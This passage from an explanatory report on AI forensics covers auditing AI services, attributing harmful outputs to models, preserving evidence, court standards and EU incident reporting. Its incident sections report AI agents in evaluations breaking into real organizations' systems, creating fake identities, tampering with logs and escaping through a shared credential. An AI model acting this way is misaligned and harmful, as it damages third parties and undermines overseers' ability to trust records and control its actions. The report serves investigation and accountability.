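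The reference can also change. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues asked 11 reference endpoints their original questions again after about six months. Ten still gave answers consistent with their earlier ones, but GLM-5's share of contradictions had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An auditor still using the old GLM-5 answers could have wrongly flagged an honest reseller of that model.

| Possible cause | What the auditor can do |
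|---|---|
| Different serving software | Run the reference with several common programs |
| Different sampling settings | Include plausible temperatures and penalties in the null hypothesis |
| Added system prompt | Repeat the test with several plausible prompts |
| Quantized weights | Compare the service with a copy quantized in the same way |
| Missing spaces or other formatting | Read the raw replies before calculating any scores |
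| Overload or a gradual update | Repeat the audit at different times and on different days |
| Outdated reference | Question the reference again on the day of the audit |
| Rate limits or cut-off replies | Count failed requests separately, as Chen did with token counts |

Adding legitimate configurations to the null hypothesis lowers the risk of a false accusation but also tends to lower the test's power. The auditor should choose these configurations before seeing the results, because a sufficiently unusual configuration can explain almost any difference.

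### What to ask the provider

The quickest way to resolve many of these questions is to ask. In 2024, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect a model's output. Together.ai mentioned quantization, and Fireworks AI mentioned reusing stored answers to similar questions. An auditor should ask a provider for:

- the exact checkpoint and the precision of its weights
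- the serving software, with its version and default sampling settings
- any system prompt, filter or stored answers that the provider adds
- any limits on reasoning or the length of replies
- the companies that supply the model, if the provider does not run it
- the conditions under which requests go to another model, and how often this happens
- the dates of any changes to these arrangements

Cai and colleagues also want providers to report token probabilities consistently and, where possible, to offer hardware attestation.

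The auditor can then set up the reference as the provider describes and repeat the test. If the difference disappears, the disclosed settings probably explain it. If it remains, the provider's description may be incomplete or wrong, and the auditor can raise a specific discrepancy. This approach requires a provider that will answer questions. Of the 17 shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 did not clearly disclose who operated them, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared.

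## Using attribution in an incident investigation

An auditor of an AI service starts with a named model and tests whether the service runs it. An incident investigator may start with nothing but the damage, and has four separate questions to answer:

- Which model produced the output?
- Which deployment did the model run in, meaning which endpoint, system prompt, memory and tools?
- Who operated that deployment?
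- Did the output cause the harm?

Finding out how an agent was deployed, who ran it, or which model wrote its output can leave the other two questions open. The matplotlib agent's operator described the deployment but stayed anonymous, and the description alone doesn't show which of the agent's several models wrote the post.

### The hierarchy of propositions

Forensic scientists sort such questions with a hierarchy of propositions, which British practitioners set out in the late 1990s. It has three main levels:

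| Level | In a burglary | With a harmful message |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The glass on the suspect's sweater came from the broken window | Model A generated the message |
| Activity | The suspect broke the window | The suspected operator's agent generated the message and sent it |
| Offense | The suspect committed burglary | The operator unlawfully threatened the victim |

A finding at one level does not establish the next. Glass from the window could have reached the sweater of a passer-by. An expert who addresses the activity has to consider how much glass usually lands on a person who breaks a window, how long it stays on clothing, and how often people have glass on their clothes for other reasons. Whether an offense occurred also depends on intent and the law, which are matters for the court.

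An investigator examining a harmful message has to consider how many people could use model A, who controlled the account that sent the message, and what instructions the model received. Suppose a comparison of outputs gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of A over any other model, and the suspected operator uses only A. If half of the other people who could have sent the message also use A, the ratio in favor of this operator is only about 2, because the comparison doesn't distinguish the operator from A's other users.

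Comparing outputs therefore addresses the source level. It can sometimes help identify the deployment too, since White and colleagues could link conversations that shared a model and a system prompt. Even then, two operators may have copied the same prompt from the internet.

### Weights, logs or outputs alone

What an investigator can find out beyond the source depends on their access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, illustrate this with an imaginary financial firm. Its AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. Three parties investigate:

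| Investigator | What they can collect | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Weights, training data and training settings | Poisoned training examples caused the behavior (high confidence) |
| The financial firm | Prompts, customer histories, stored documents, tool-call traces and logs of policy checks | How the assistant's deployment contributed (medium confidence) |
| A regulator | Reported outputs and whatever the others hand over | The assistant behaved harmfully, for unknown reasons (low confidence) |

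From the outside, several causes would look alike. Someone could have poisoned the training examples, corrupted a document the assistant consults, or hidden instructions in its input. A model update or a weakness in the transaction system could also be the cause. The suspicious document does not reproduce the behavior on its own, so the firm can rule out some of these explanations, but only the provider can examine the training data. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat even the results of the provider's techniques as indicators of a cause rather than proof. They also want investigators to consider whether nobody attacked the system and the model produced a harmful output while working normally.

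Their workflow is a proposal, and they have not yet tested it on a collection of real investigations.

### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the most fleeting evidence to the most durable:

1. the processor memory that holds the model's calculations, which the next request may overwrite
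2. the full text the model received, including its system prompt and any retrieved documents
3. network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. the memory of the computer that runs the agent
5. logs of requests, replies and routing decisions
6. the collection of documents that the system searches
7. saved traces of the agent's actions, and its stored memory
8. checkpoints and weights
9. training data and records of how the developer made the model

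The first three items usually survive only if someone was already recording them. The last two are the most durable and often explain the most, but usually only the developer has them. An organization that suffers harm may therefore be among the least able to find the cause.

The second item, the full text the model received, is especially valuable for comparing outputs because it lets the examiner produce reference samples under nearly the same conditions as the questioned output. Otherwise, the examiner has to guess the prompt.

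A model checkpoint remains available only to whoever holds it. In the imaginary case, the regulator saves transcripts and the version name the service reported, then learns that the provider has already updated the model. Any sample the regulator collects from then on comes from the new model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an observed behavior to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. A provider would have to create this record when the behavior occurs, because nobody can reconstruct it after an update.

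### Preservation and custody

An investigator also has to show later that the evidence is unchanged. Investigators usually calculate a hash of each file when they receive it, store the original where nobody can edit it, and log everyone who handles it, a record called the chain of custody. For a questioned message, the original should include the formatting and sending details, which a screenshot would lose. Whoever holds the weights and datasets can hash them too, but a document store or an agent's memory keeps changing, so a copy shows only its state at one moment.

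Investigators who lack access should ask the provider early to keep its logs and the checkpoint. They should also be careful about where they send the evidence. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, it first tried to analyze the attackers' commands with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly released model, on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. An examiner who submits a dangerous message to several commercial services for comparison could run into the same filters, and would reveal the evidence to companies that may be parties to the case.

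### How investigators identified the models in recent intrusions

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how little a victim may learn about the model from its records. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. From these it reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model powered the system, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly released one.

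The answer came from ordinary digital evidence. OpenAI had received alerts about unexpected behavior in its own cybersecurity tests. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

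Comparing outputs would probably have failed in this case. The main model had never been available to the public, so no outsider could have collected a reference sample, and a closed-set classifier would have had to name some other model. On July 25, twelve days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI stopped running the research model. It later moved the checkpoints to restricted storage. From then on, any test of the model required OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work by outside investigators on the company's premises.

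OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so they had no questioned output to examine. Anthropic had run the tests on particular models and kept the transcripts, so it did not need to infer which model was responsible.

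A search can miss an incident even when the records are good. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that the first search had overlooked, this one involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was also investigating its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an alert about data leaving through the Tor anonymity network led staff to the transcripts. In 122 runs with seven models, they counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The people the agents contacted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had much less information. An account name did not correspond to one agent, because one agent had created several fake identities and later agents found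 and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

In an earlier case, the people giving the instructions were outsiders. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company's threat intelligence team detected on its own service. The attackers were using Claude through Anthropic, so the model's identity was never in doubt. Anthropic said the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it published no network addresses, code samples or captured traffic that would let others check this.

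In each case, investigators identified the model from credentials, accounts or test records, and none of these organizations describes comparing outputs to do so. But the cases are a biased sample, because the organizations that could identify the models and publish their findings were the ones that held the records. If an attacker runs an openly released model on private computers, no provider has a log to search, and the case may never appear in a public report that names the model.

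### Using the model to study the cause

Anthropic did run its models again, but to study why the intrusions happened. It restarted each model from chosen points in the transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence the model saw. Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue when the altered transcript contained clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Mythos 5 usually continued even when evidence that the target was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

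These tests also showed that a single transcript can be misleading. In the original incident, an unreleased research model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real, but in most of the re-runs it continued. An investigator with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model would reliably stop. Testing whether it does requires the exact checkpoint, which is another reason to ask a developer to keep it.

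### A dispute over a model's ancestry

Attribution can also concern the source of a model rather than of a message, as when one developer is accused of building its model on another's. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B instead of training it from scratch. Huawei had just released the model's weights, so the group could compare them directly with Qwen's. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models in how the spread of their weights varied from layer to layer. Huawei's research laboratory denied building Pangu by further training another company's model, and said it had followed the license terms for the open-source code it used.

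The figure is in the range typical of derived models, so it fits HonestAGI's claim. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an examiner would also need to know how often independently trained models with similar designs reach 0.927. The best evidence would be Huawei's training records, which would show whether the company started from Qwen's weights, but Huawei kept them private.

The accusation rested on weights, and comparing the two models' writing would not have settled it, since distillation can also produce a shared style.

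### What comparison adds to other records

Each kind of record has its own weaknesses:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's request log | The model, account, prompt and reply | The provider may have deleted it, or may have an interest in the outcome |
| Account and payment records | Who registered and who paid | Someone else may have used the account |
| Tool-call traces | What an agent did, and when | An agent or an intruder may have altered them |
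| Comparison of outputs | Which model's output the message resembles | The source may be a close relative or an imitator, or someone may have edited the message |

These weaknesses appeared in a real incident, in which many of OpenAI's test agents shared a single credential for the software service through which they escaped. The credential alone therefore could not identify an individual agent. Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents in the same incident tried to tamper with logs.

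If a provider's log contains the exact message, it is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between outputs. Suppose the log records the wrong model for 1 in 1,000 requests, and a comparison of outputs gives a likelihood ratio of 20 against the recorded model. The odds that the log is right fall from 999 to 1 to about 50 to 1. The discrepancy would justify checking the log, but not concluding that it is wrong.

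Comparison adds more when the provider is unknown, when nobody kept the logs, or when the records list several models without showing which one wrote the message. It can also show that messages from one account probably came from different models.

### A worked case

The following case is invented. On March 3, during a contamination warning, a 400-word post on a town's website tells residents that their tap water is safe to drink. A contractor runs the site with an AI agent that writes and publishes notices. The agent can call three models, A, B and C, and A and C come from the same developer. The contractor's records show that the agent published the post, but a fault on March 1 stopped the system from recording which model wrote each notice. The investigation begins on April 20, ten days after A's developer withdrew the checkpoint and began serving a successor under the same name.

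The investigator saves the post with its formatting and time stamp, hashes the file, and asks the contractor and both developers to keep everything they have. Nobody outside the developer can still query the withdrawn checkpoint, but the contractor has an archive of 960 notices from January and February, each labeled with the model that wrote it. Model A wrote 480, B wrote 360 and C wrote 120, all under the system prompt still in use in March.

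The examiner's first proposition is that the withdrawn checkpoint of A generated the post, and the alternative is that B or C did. The alternative can be this narrow because the agent could not call any other model.

Next, the examiner chooses a method that uses word and character frequencies and removes phrases that appear in every notice, such as the town's address. The examiner calibrates the method on the January notices and tests it on the February ones before scoring the post. Of the 240 February notices by B and C, four receive a ratio of 20 or more in favor of A, and all four are by C.

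The post's score has a probability of 0.30 if A wrote it, 0.005 if B did and 0.045 if C did. The agent had used B three times as often as C, so the likelihood ratio is

LR = 0.30 / (0.75 × 0.005 + 0.25 × 0.045) = 0.30 / 0.015 = 20

The ratio would be only about 7 if C were the only alternative. A town employee might also have edited the post before publication, so the examiner has colleagues edit the archived notices in a similar way and recalibrates the method. The original ratio then falls to 8.

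The written conclusion could read:

> The examiner compared the March 3 post with notices the same agent published in January and February. The post's measured features are about 20 times more probable if the checkpoint of model A in service at the time generated it than if model B or model C did. If an employee lightly edited the post, the ratio is about 8. The examiner did not test whether a person or another model wrote the post. The comparison does not show what instructions the agent received or whether anyone drank the water because of the post.

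The examiner should not write that A is the source "with 95% certainty". That figure combines the ratio of 20 with even prior odds, based on the agent's use of A for half of its earlier notices. The investigator can make this calculation and change the prior odds if other evidence turns up.

Model A's developer finds a request in its logs from one minute before publication, with a reply identical to the post. This makes the comparison almost unnecessary. The log also contains the text that the model received, including an all-clear notice from the previous year that nobody had deleted from the agent's documents. The model had accurately summarized the wrong notice, which no comparison of writing style could have revealed.

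### Investigative leads and evidence for a court

An investigator can act on weaker evidence than a court should accept. If a classifier ranks model A first among ten, the investigator has enough reason to ask A's developer to preserve its logs, because a mistaken request does little harm, while a mistaken finding in court could take away someone's business or freedom. The FBI made this distinction for voices. After its laboratory gave up spectrograms, it adopted automatic speaker recognition, but Morrison and Thompson report that in 2011 it was using the new systems only to guide investigations.

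US courts have two main tests for scientific evidence. The *Frye* test, which dates from 1923 and is still used in some states, requires that experts in the field generally accept the method. Federal courts follow the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, which requires the judge to assess whether the method is reliable. Mikros lists the factors: whether the method is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and whether other experts accept it. The 1999 *Kumho Tire* decision extended this assessment to expert witnesses who are not scientists.

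Voice comparison has had mixed results under these tests. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal judge excluded the defense's voice comparison, which was based on listening and spectrograms. The judge found that scientists did not widely accept the technique and that its error rates were unknown and varied greatly with the conditions. Morrison and Thompson (2017) found no reported case since then in which spectrogram evidence had survived a Daubert challenge. In *United States v. Ahmed* (2015), a terrorism case in New York, a federal court held a long hearing on evidence from automatic methods, but the case ended in a plea agreement before the judge ruled on the evidence.

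Model attribution does well on the first Daubert factor, since anyone can test a method on outputs of known origin. Error rates are a bigger problem because they can change as much with the test conditions as LLMmap's did, and a judge could object to that for the same reason as in *Angleton*. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that AI forensics also lacks mature standards and trained investigators. A method published a few months ago can hardly have won general acceptance. Mikros advises experts to limit their claims to particular model versions and keep their benchmarks current, which would at least make the stated error rate relevant to the case.

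If a court excludes an expert, jurors may still make the comparison themselves. In a 2013 case in Puerto Rico, the court excluded a voice expert because it thought jurors could compare the recordings without help. Morrison and Thompson think that confidence was misplaced, because people vary widely in this ability and tend to overestimate it. Jurors who use chatbots every day might be just as confident that a post "sounds like ChatGPT".

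### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Under the current federal rules, a party could try to avoid the Daubert test by submitting a program's output without an expert to explain it. A jury could then see an attribution tool's report that a message is "97% likely" to come from a certain model. Proposed Rule 707 would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

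The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The rule still needs the approval of the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it. On the usual timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The rule would make little difference to an examiner who testifies in person, because Rule 702, the existing rule on expert testimony, already applies.

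### Reporting a serious incident in the European Union

A provider may have to report an incident to a regulator before anyone has finished investigating it. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident once it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is due within 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or within ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. The provider can submit an incomplete report and add to it later.

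The standard of proof is therefore much lower than in court. If a company's records show that its system was reasonably likely to have been involved, the company can't wait for a calibrated likelihood ratio. A resemblance between outputs might contribute to that judgment, but it would rarely be enough alone, because the duty concerns the system's role in the harm and not just whether it produced a text.

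Other articles affect what an investigator will find. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point to Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19, which requires providers to keep those logs. Under Article 26, an organization that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities. If the organization can't reach the provider, the reporting duties in Article 73 apply to the organization instead.

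The Act applies in stages, so the investigator has to check which duties were in force for the system on the date of the incident. Most of these rules were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

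Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident. Until the provider has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a hosted model, replacing the checkpoint could be such an alteration.
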